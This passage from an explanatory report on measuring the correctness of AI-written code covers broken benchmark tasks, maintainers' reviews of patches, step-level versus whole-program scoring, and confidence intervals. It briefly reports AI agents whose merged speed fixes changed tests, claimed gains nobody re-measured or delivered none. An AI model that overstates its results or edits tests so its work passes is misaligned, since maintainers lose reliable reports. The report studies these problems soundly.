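Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict or descriptions that leave out what the tests require. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks have misleading descriptions, or tests that check so little that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named tests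 that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

These percentages are all out of 731 tasks, but the reviewers looked at only 286, so they are correct only if the other 445 are all sound. If one in ten of those were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to about 40%. The filter may also have missed more tests that were too lenient than too strict, because faulty code that passes a lenient test looks like a success and doesn't add to the failed attempts that reveal a strict one.

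The audit also can't show how often the engineers would call an ordinary task broken, because every task they saw had already been flagged as suspicious. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped with both problems.

The audit also casts doubt on some of the passes. The best score on the 731 tasks was 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. Even if all of those were on broken tasks, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review found broken, or 105 of the engineers' 249. Some of these passes could be due to thin tests or good guesses, but a model may also have known the answer already. In its earlier audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for. The model's written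 reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

Attempts to repair a benchmark run into the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. When its researchers inspected their work, they found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on quirks of the developers' patches, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

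### What project maintainers turned down

A project's maintainers judge a patch by more than its behaviour. In March, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which it showed maintainers patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests (METR, 2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

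The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to METR's appendix, 265 of these had passed the automated grader. The other 31 match the number of failing patches that maintainers reviewed as a side check. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and rated how close it was to being acceptable. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

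METR also slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR took this as a measure of how noisy such decisions are and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, acceptance by maintainers was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment, and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together the two gaps imply the underlying averages. If *T* is the automated score and *M* the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

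*T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives an automated score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment. METR summarizes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of such patches even after the adjustment, but the averages suggest a little over 40%.

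The adjustment uses a 68% figure based on only 47 human patches. A 95% interval for that figure runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its published intervals. Using the ends of that range instead of 68% would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. There is still a gap, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

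Dividing by 0.68 is also debatable, because it treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. The issues were old, and a maintainer may have had good reason to want something better now. To the extent that those rejections were sound, the unadjusted gap is more meaningful.

Some of the variation between projects may come from the individual reviewers. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one maintainer each, so it's unclear whether models do worse on pytest or its maintainer was stricter.

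METR found weaker signs that the acceptance rate was also rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so the results don't show the acceptance rate of current models. The models also couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor usually would.

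### A merge rate is not a correctness rate

METR sorted the refusals by main reason. A patch could fail in its core functionality, meaning it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. It could break other code. Or its code could be poor quality, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons are findings that the program does something wrong.

The number of refusals under each heading therefore matters more for correctness than the overall rate. METR presents this breakdown in a bar chart and gives no percentages in its text, but it does describe how the mix changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did markedly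 worse on quality than the Anthropic models. Simon Ritter, an engineer interviewed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), interpreted the results as showing that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code.

Without those shares, the data fit a wide range of correctness rates. Suppose maintainers accept 39 of every 100 patches that pass the tests, and half of the 61 refusals concern quality alone. The maintainers would then have found no functional fault in about 70 of the 100. Some of those 70 could still be incorrect, because the maintainers read the patches without the automated checks that their projects normally run.

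METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller and earlier study, counted each kind of fault separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting patches. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. Of these four, one had faulty core functionality, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other quality problems. None was ready to merge, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one. Four patches are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that code can mostly work even when none of it is ready to merge.

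Maintainers also merge patches that don't do what their descriptions promise. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 fixes in which AI agents tried to make public software run faster or use fewer resources. Projects merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. The researchers re-ran 30 of the merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or made performance worse. All 30 also changed a test, so they don't represent merged fixes in general.

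In this study, whether a fix was merged was more closely tied to the agent's record in the project than to evidence that the fix worked. Acceptance reached 70% where the agent had a good record, against 31% to 37% where it didn't. Fixes with tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them. In one case, an agent reported that a scheduling function now ran 85 times faster. Two maintainers approved and merged the fix within about an hour, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement.

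Qi and colleagues also found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. A speed fix is normally meant to leave results unchanged, so such a change is more suspicious than a difference between two attempts to repair the same bug. Someone still has to decide, for each of the 14, whether users needed the old behaviour.

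## Should reviewers score whole programs or single steps?

METR's maintainers gave one verdict per patch, and IBM's judge gave one yes-or-no answer per workflow. Reviewers can also label the parts of a program separately, which shows where it goes wrong. Scores by part are usually much higher than scores for whole programs, because a program with one bad part often has many good ones. Readers therefore need to know whether a rate counts programs or parts.

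### Units and summaries

Reviewers of generated code mostly choose among four units:

- A line is one line of code.
- A step is one operation in a procedure, such as an action block in an IBM workflow.
- A requirement is one thing the requester asked for, however many lines or steps it takes.
- A whole program is right only if it does everything the requester intended.

Some languages define what a step is. *FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026) studies GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. In GitHub Actions workflow files, each job is a series of steps, and each step either runs a shell command or calls a reusable component. Evaluators must still decide what makes a step correct. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a strict measure that requires both the action and its parameters to match a reference workflow.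 Written reasoning has no fixed steps. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of mathematical solutions with labelled errors, notes that steps of inconsistent size make it hard to hold annotators to one standard.

A reviewer can summarize step labels in several ways. Suppose Program A has two steps, both right, and Program B has ten, of which steps 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 are wrong.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
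|---|---|---|
| Pooled step rate | 7 right steps out of 12 | 58% |
| Average of per-program rates | Mean of 100% and 50% | 75% |
| Position of the first error | None in A, step 3 in B | No single figure |
| All steps correct | 1 program out of 2 | 50% |

The pooled rate gives long programs more weight, while the average counts every program equally. A model that handles short programs well and long ones badly will therefore score higher on the average than on the pooled rate.

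The position of the first error takes less work to record, because the reviewer can stop there, as annotators did in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). With such labels, program B would have two right steps, one wrong step and seven unknown ones, so nobody could compute its step rate. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues also recorded the first false step when they labelled solutions to physics problems in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). They chose this over recording the step most responsible for the final answer, which requires a further and less reliable judgement about causes.

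### From step rates to program rates

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out how step accuracy would translate into task accuracy if every step had the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, and the model never corrected a mistake. The probability that all *t* steps are right is then *p*^*t*. At 95% per step, a ten-step program is entirely right with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The probability falls below one half at 14 steps. For 95% of ten-step programs to be entirely right, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

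Without those assumptions, the same step rate can be consistent with almost any program rate. Suppose 100 programs have ten steps each, and 900 of the 1,000 steps are right. If the 100 wrong steps make up ten whole programs, 90% of the programs are correct, but if each program has one wrong step, none are. The pooled step rate and the average of per-program rates are 90% in both cases. If step errors were independent, about 35% of the programs would be correct.

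The same reasoning gives limits for any step rate. Let *r* be the share of steps that are right in programs of *n* steps. The share of programs with every step right is at most *r*, when the faults fill as few programs as possible. It is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *r*), or zero if that is negative, when no two faults share a program. For ten-step programs:

| Steps right | Fewest programs entirely right | If errors are independent | Most programs entirely right |
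|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

A very high step rate is therefore informative about programs of this length even if nobody knows how the errors fall.

When errors cluster, more programs are free of errors than *p*^*t* predicts. Errors may cluster because some requests are harder than others, or because one mistake leads to another. Sinha and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words and asking them to keep a running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. When the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier answers, accuracy on later steps fell, except in models that reason before answering. The models answered turn by turn, so the result is only suggestive about programs that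 a model writes in one go.

Uneven difficulty can have the opposite effect. If a model gets only the email step wrong in every ten-step workflow, 90% of its steps are right but no workflow is entirely right.

Accuracy also does not always fall with length as the formula implies. *AgentOrch* (2026) tests 45 models on two ways of running a workflow. When the models planned the whole workflow at once, their accuracy fell from 18.8% on short workflows to 8.3% on long ones. When they proceeded step by step, it stayed between 45% and 47%. An evaluator who wants the rate for whole programs should therefore score whole programs rather than estimate the rate from the formula.

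### Scoring the snapshot workflow

The snapshot program deletes snapshots tagged "Keep" because step 3 matches only lowercase "keep". The program's step score depends on whether the reviewer judges each step by what it did with its input or by whether its result was what the administrator wanted.

| Step | Given the input it received | Given what the administrator wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the snapshots | Right | Right |
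| 2. Narrow to those older than 30 days | Right | Right |
| 3. Exclude those tagged "keep" | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. Delete the rest | Right | Wrong |
| 5. Email a report | Right | Right |
| Score | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Step 4 deletes exactly the snapshots on its list, but the list is wrong. Step 5 sends a report with an accurate count. A reviewer who expected the report to name the deleted snapshots would mark step 5 wrong too.

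The program's score depends on the unit reviewers use. Of its 15 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments, one is faulty, so 93% are right. The request contains roughly four requirements: touch only snapshots older than 30 days, spare the marked ones, delete everything else, and send a report. The program meets three of them, or 75%, and fails if scored as a whole.

Judging each step by its own input helps reviewers find the step to repair, because a fault isn't counted again in later steps. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy this way. Huang and colleagues remove inherited mistakes by having the model predict each step from the steps the developers wrote. Their system exactly reproduced the developers' next step 51% of the time. That figure is relevant to a developer who wants suggestions while writing a workflow, but it doesn't show how often a model would write a whole workflow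 correctly by itself.

Judging by the intended result can count many consequences of a single fault as further faults. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined 450 runs of AI agents in customer service, data analysis and document processing, and attributed 63% of failing steps to earlier errors. They treated a failure as inherited whenever a step feeding into it had also failed, so their rule will sometimes attribute a mistake to an earlier step that didn't cause it. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are now old, and the proportion may differ for newer models.

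### What a list of right steps can hide

If the model had left out step 3, the remaining four steps would all look right, and a reviewer who scored only those steps would give the program 100%. But the program would delete every old snapshot, regardless of its tags. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) contains a similar case, in which a shortened workflow still includes printing the shipping label but omits sending the package. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to go through the request and look for each requirement in the program.

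A score based only on the steps present also rewards a model for leaving out anything doubtful. *DRFLOW* (2026) describes a step from Claude Opus 4.5 about passing a data deletion request on to a company's vendors. The step belonged in the workflow but went beyond the evidence. Deleting it would raise the share of well-supported steps but leave a gap in the procedure.

Steps can also be in the wrong order. Suppose an automation deletes the old snapshots and then filters out those tagged "keep". All five operations are there with the right settings, but the filter runs too late to protect the tagged snapshots.

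Faults can also occur in the connections between steps. If the deletion loop in the snapshot program read `old` instead of `rest`, the filter would produce a correct list that nothing used. The check that Wrenn and colleagues describe would probably miss this, because it tests whether inputs have the right type, and both variables are lists of snapshots. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) finds similar faults in systems that generate several workflows and choose one by vote. It examines cases in which a wrong workflow beat a correct one. Among the wrong workflows that won by larger margins, 36.4% used the right tools in the right order, but none had all the right inputs. One workflow put data from the correct earlier step into the wrong input slot.

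Finally, a step can be reasonable on its own but harmful combined with the step before it, like step 4 of the snapshot program. A reviewer who sees only "delete these snapshots" has no reason to object.

Guo and colleagues classified the failures in a separate set of 523 runs. Missing steps made up 8%, wrong order 5%, and loss of information between steps 11%, so about a quarter of the failures were hard to see by looking at one step at a time. They also found that an LLM judge assessing each step separately caught 67% of the 195 steps that human experts had rated as failing. The same judge with the same scoring guide caught 89% when it also knew which steps depended on which. Looking only at the final output caught 41%, though this comparison is a little unfair because an early fault counts as caught only if it visibly spoils that output.

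Formal checks on individual steps can also miss defects in the workflow as a whole. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check 40 workflows that tell an AI agent how to answer questions about research papers. Some conditions applied to individual steps and others to the whole workflow, such as a rule that the agent must judge each answer option without being influenced by its verdict on the previous one. With all the conditions in force, 21 workflows failed. With only the step-level conditions, 8 failed, so those conditions missed the defects in the other 13.

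Showing people how the steps connect helps them catch some errors but not others. In a user study, *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent had to find new reviews but never compared them with the existing ones. The final output didn't reveal this, but a diagram of the steps showed the missing link. Participants with such diagrams still reached the wrong judgement in 8 of 23 sessions. The diagrams were less useful when the error was in the content, such as a fictional place name in a CV. The misspelt tag is also a content error, so a diagram of the snapshot workflow would look correct.

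### Do reviewers agree more about smaller units?

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) had reason to prefer labelling by line. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, they studied how language models solve mathematical word problems in Python and sorted the programs into six classes: those that call a library function, use basic arithmetic, rebuild a library function from scratch, search through every possible answer, jumble several methods, or return an answer with no working.

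When the annotators assigned one of these classes to a whole program, their agreement was low, though the paper gives no figure. They then switched to marking each line, noting for example whether it copied information from the question, what kind of processing it did, and whether it returned the result. A simple algorithm turned the marks into a class for the program. Two annotators independently labelled 50 of the 300 programs this way, and agreed on 93% of the lines and on the class of all 50 programs.

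The new method gave the annotators smaller questions and used a fixed rule, instead of each annotator's own judgment, to score partly correct programs. Either change could account for the improvement.

These labels describe how a program solves a problem, not whether the solution is correct, so they are limited evidence about semantic correctness. Reviewers can easily tell from the code that a program searches through every possible answer. But whether the line that looks for "keep" is right depends on how people in the office type, and two reviewers could agree that it is right and both be wrong.

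The rule for combining labels would also be less tolerant of disagreement. Reviewers can disagree about one line and still agree on a program's method, but if a program is correct only when every line is correct, one disputed line can be enough to split them. If two reviewers agreed about the correctness of 93% of lines, with disagreements scattered independently, more than half of ten-line programs would contain at least one disputed line.

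In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 step-by-step physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64%. Part of the gap is due to chance, because two people who guess will match far more often on a yes-or-no question than on a step number. But many annotators who agreed that a solution contained an error still chose different steps.

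Reviewers can agree well about whether a step is correct if they have something to compare it with. Huang and colleagues had two people grade 350 generated shell scripts, all different from the developers' own, as correct, almost correct or incorrect. The graders could see the developers' script and the surrounding workflow. Their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. One generated script used `pip install` where the original used `pip3 install`, a difference that often has no effect but that an exact comparison counts as an error.

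### When few items are wrong

The Lean4Agent study also shows how a low error rate per item relates to the workflows containing those items. The system describes each step by the conditions that must hold before it and those that should hold after it. Lean then checks whether the earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. A language model wrote the conditions from the workflow's plain-language instructions, so the researchers had to check whether the conditions matched what the instructions meant.

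A manual review of 12 workflows, with 165 steps and 1,460 conditions in total, found 36 conditions (2.47%) that misstated the intention. Correcting all 36 changed none of the 12 verification results.

Each workflow had about 122 conditions, so an error rate of 2.47% per condition means the average workflow had three wrong ones. If the errors were independent, only about one workflow in twenty would have none. But the errors could also have been concentrated in a few workflows, and the rate per condition doesn't show which was the case.

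It also doesn't show whether an error matters. The 36 errors didn't change the verdicts, but one wrong line out of 15 in the snapshot program destroys data that people wanted to keep. To find out, someone has to correct the errors and see whether the result changes, as Wang, Huang and colleagues did.

The finding is reassuring but rests on few workflows. Of the 36 wrong conditions, 34 were too permissive, and most of those described what a step needs before it starts. Making such a condition stricter can change a workflow's result only from pass to fail, so the main test was whether any of the six workflows that had passed would now fail. Even if one in ten passing workflows would fail after such corrections, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six did.

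A workflow can pass verification and still fail to do its job. Passing shows only that the workflow is consistent, assuming the model carries out each step properly. On the questions about research papers, workflows that passed led to a correct answer 36.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for those that failed. The 2.47% is an error rate for descriptions of steps, so it doesn't mean that 97.5% of the workflows work.

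### Choosing the unit

Step labels are the right choice for diagnosis. A whole-program score can show a developer that 45% of workflows fail, but step labels can also show that most of the faults are in filtering steps, so the developer knows where to start. Guo and colleagues tried their step-level system with 18 engineers for four months, and the median time to find the root cause of a failure fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The system also included automatic regression tests, so step-level scoring may not account for all of the improvement.

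Partial credit is useful for comparing systems, particularly on tasks so hard that few attempts succeed completely. But turning it into a pass rate requires a cutoff, and the rate depends heavily on which cutoff is used. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, 53.9% of runs passed with a cutoff of 75%, 31.7% with 85%, and 7.4% with 95%. The ranking of the systems changed much less, though one system ranked seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate at the 85% cutoff. An 85% cutoff applied to lines of code would pass the snapshot program.

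Scoring by requirement suits a request with several separable parts, and it exposes omissions that scoring the existing steps would hide. This is one reason evaluators of DevAI, a benchmark of AI development tasks, label requirements. But someone has to write the list of requirements, and an evaluator must check them all together to know whether the software is ready. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks whose requirements arrived in stages. After a model repaired one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had been working, 11.4% failed at a later check. A task counted as complete only if every requirement passed and the software's original functions still worked. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1% of the tasks when it received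 both new requirements and reports of its failures.

An evaluator should decide which rate to put first based on how people will use the code. If a developer approves each suggested step before adding it, the rate per step is a fair guide to how often the developer will need to intervene. If the program will run unattended, the evaluator needs the share of whole programs that are right. That share matters most when a mistake is hard to reverse, such as when a workflow deletes storage. Wrenn and colleagues conclude from their results that a person still needs to review each workflow before it runs.

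A reviewer can label both the steps and the whole program in one reading. For the snapshot workflow, the reviewer would mark the five steps, then check whether the program omits anything requested, follow the list of snapshots from one step to the next, and give a separate verdict on the whole program. The step labels show what to repair, and the verdicts give the correctness rate. The sample size for that rate is the number of programs, because steps from the same program are not independent observations.

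## How many programs must be read?

A reviewer who finds 41 of 50 programs correct estimates a correctness rate of 82%, but another 50 programs would probably give a different figure. How much the estimate varies between samples depends on the sample size and the correctness rate, so the reviewer can work out in advance how many programs to read. The standard formulas assume that every label is correct. Wrong labels add a separate error, which reading more programs doesn't remove.

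### The standard error

Score each program 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the share of right programs in the whole set. A randomly chosen program scores 1 with probability *p*, so the average score is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

If the draws are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right programs among *n* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The estimated rate is that number divided by *n*. Dividing by *n* divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate:

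SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators usually use the estimate instead. If 41 of 50 programs are right, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/50), or 5.4 percentage points.

In a large sample, the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval, called a normal interval after the normal distribution, therefore extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 71% to 93%. The 95% describes the method, so if many reviewers each drew their own sample and computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

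To get a margin of *e* on either side, an evaluator has to read *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² programs, rounded up.

| Margin | True rate near 50% | Near 80% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many programs. A rate near one half needs the largest sample, so an evaluator who can't estimate the rate can plan for that case. Software engineering researchers often call the sample-size calculation Cochran's formula. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) uses it to calculate minimum sizes of 384 and 383 for two random samples of repositories, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

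The required sample size depends little on how many programs exist, unless the set is small. If the reviewer draws from a set of *N* programs and never picks the same one twice, the required sample shrinks from *n* to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*). For a margin of 5 points at a rate near one half, the reviewer must read 132 programs out of 200, 323 out of 2,000, or 384 out of 200,000. A company with 200,000 programs therefore has to read only about 60 more than a company with 2,000. *A Systematic Literature Review on the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) calculates that a sample from 1,217 research papers, with a margin of 7 points, needs 125 papers at 90% confidence and 266 at 99%.

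This reduction applies only if the evaluator wants to know about those *N* programs and no others. A company that uses last month's 2,000 workflows to predict next month's can't apply the reduction, and would still be somewhat uncertain about next month's workflows after reading all 2,000.

### A better interval for small samples

The normal interval fails when every program in the sample is right. The estimate is then 100% and the standard error is √(1 × 0/50), which is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such zero-width intervals when they applied the method to real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions. Other intervals ran past 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.)

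They also measured coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true rate. They drew true rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and computed an interval for every set. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse with fewer questions.

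The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 held up much better. The normal interval computes one standard error from the estimate and uses it throughout. Wilson's method tries each possible true rate *p* in turn, works out the standard error that goes with it, and keeps *p* if the estimate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With *p̂* for the estimate and *z* for 1.96, the ends of the interval are the two solutions of

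(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

This is a quadratic equation in *p*, and solving it gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 41 right out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 69% to 90%, a little lower than the normal interval. For 50 out of 50, it runs from 93% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every rate as equally plausible and then updates on the labels. In the simplest case, with one model and independent questions, its coverage was about as good as Wilson's. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be. Any of these three intervals can be computed in a line or two of Python, so an evaluator with a few dozen labels has no practical reason to use the normal interval.

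### Is the first model better than the second?

In IBM's workflow study, the best model satisfied 16 of 29 prompts, or 55.2%. Wrenn and colleagues give no confidence interval. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 72%, so the true rate could plausibly be well under half or above two thirds.

The runner-up, mistral-medium, satisfied 13 prompts (44.8%), with an interval of 28% to 62%. The two models' intervals overlap heavily, but intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the models had worked on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 13 points. The observed gap is 10 points, so its 95% interval would run from −15 to +36. Two equally good models would differ by three or more prompts about half the time.

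A company that has to choose one of them still has a weak reason to prefer the leader if the two cost the same. The Bayesian method, again treating the two samples as separate, gives about a 78% chance that the leader is better.

Both models actually worked on the same 29 prompts, which allows a paired comparison. Some prompts are easy for every model and some are hard for every model, and these reveal nothing about which model is better. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes them. Suppose two models each attempt the same 200 prompts:

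| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 106 | 24 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 60 |

Model A gets 65% right and model B gets 58% on the same prompts. Treating the results as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of −2.5 to +16.5 points, which includes zero. Pairing the results by prompt narrows the interval to +1.4 to +12.6, which excludes zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for comparing AI agents. The test uses only the 34 prompts on which the models differ, of which A gets 24 right and B gets 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2.4% of the time.

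The totals in IBM's study don't show which prompts both models satisfied. The evidence for llama-4-maverick is strongest if it satisfied all 13 prompts that mistral-medium did, plus three more. The models would then differ on only three prompts, and if they were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model 25% of the time. Any other overlap would make the evidence weaker, so the study can't support ranking llama-4-maverick above mistral-medium.

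The same reasoning supports some of the other rankings. The leader's advantage over gpt-oss-120b, which satisfied two prompts, is significant however many prompts both models satisfied, because the probability of so uneven a split is at most 0.13%. For granite-4-h-small, which satisfied five, that probability is at most 2.7%. The leader's advantage over each of the two models that satisfied ten prompts reaches the conventional 5% level only if the leader also satisfied all ten.

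But six models make 15 pairs, and an evaluator who tests all 15 at the 5% level has 15 chances of finding a difference that isn't there. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can therefore run every pairwise comparison and apply Holm's correction to all of them, including those the evaluator doesn't want to report. With 15 pairs, Holm's procedure first requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.33%, and only the advantage over gpt-oss-120b is sure to pass.

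Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison, but only 8 in a paired one. If each model answers every question many times and the evaluator averages the scores, 2 to 4 points is enough. Averaging takes little effort when tests grade the programs, but without tests a reviewer has to read every extra answer.

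An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many prompts a comparison needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*d*²,

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the paired differences. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. In Miller's example, detecting 3 points takes about 969 questions. That example assumes scores without any run-to-run randomness. With the amount of randomness Miller assumes elsewhere, and one answer per question, *V* is four times as large and the figure rises to nearly 3,900. A gap of 10 points, like the one between IBM's top two models, would need about 350 prompts, and a reviewer would have to read two programs for each.

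### Repeated runs and steps from one program

The formulas so far assume that labels are independent, but labels often come in clusters, such as those for eight workflows generated from one prompt or ten steps in one program. If the first workflow for a prompt is wrong because the prompt is hard, the other seven are more likely to be wrong too, so reading them adds less information than reading workflows for seven other prompts.

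Suppose each cluster has *m* labels with variance *v*, and any two labels in it have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum is *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*, so the variance of their average is

(*v*/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If the labels were independent, the variance would be *v*/*m*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

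For example, a reviewer labels 1,000 steps from 100 ten-step programs, and labels within the same program have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 steps give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. If 90% of the steps are right, the 95% margin of error is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the steps were independent. With a correlation of 1, every step in a program would have the same label, and the 1,000 steps would give only as much precision as 100 independent ones.

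A correlation of 0.3 within clusters is realistic. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of a problem as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clusters roughly tripled the standard error.

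Repeated runs of AI agents are often more strongly correlated than that. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest. A high correlation is good for users because the agent behaves consistently, but an evaluator then learns little from repeating a question.

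This affects IBM's rates for structural validity, each of which comes from 232 runs, eight attempts at each of 29 prompts. At a rate of 90.5%, 232 independent runs would give a margin of error of about 4 points. If IBM's runs were correlated as strongly as the GAIA runs, they are equivalent to 36 to 74 independent runs, and the margin is 7 to 10 points.

An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on more prompts before more runs. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of the average score into two parts. With *T* runs of each of *n* tasks, it is

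*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nT*),

where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. For a fixed total of *nT* runs, the second part stays the same, and only more tasks can reduce the first. When *B* is five times *W*, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. (Another formula in the same paper divides by the total number of runs as though they were all independent, which makes the standard error too small.)

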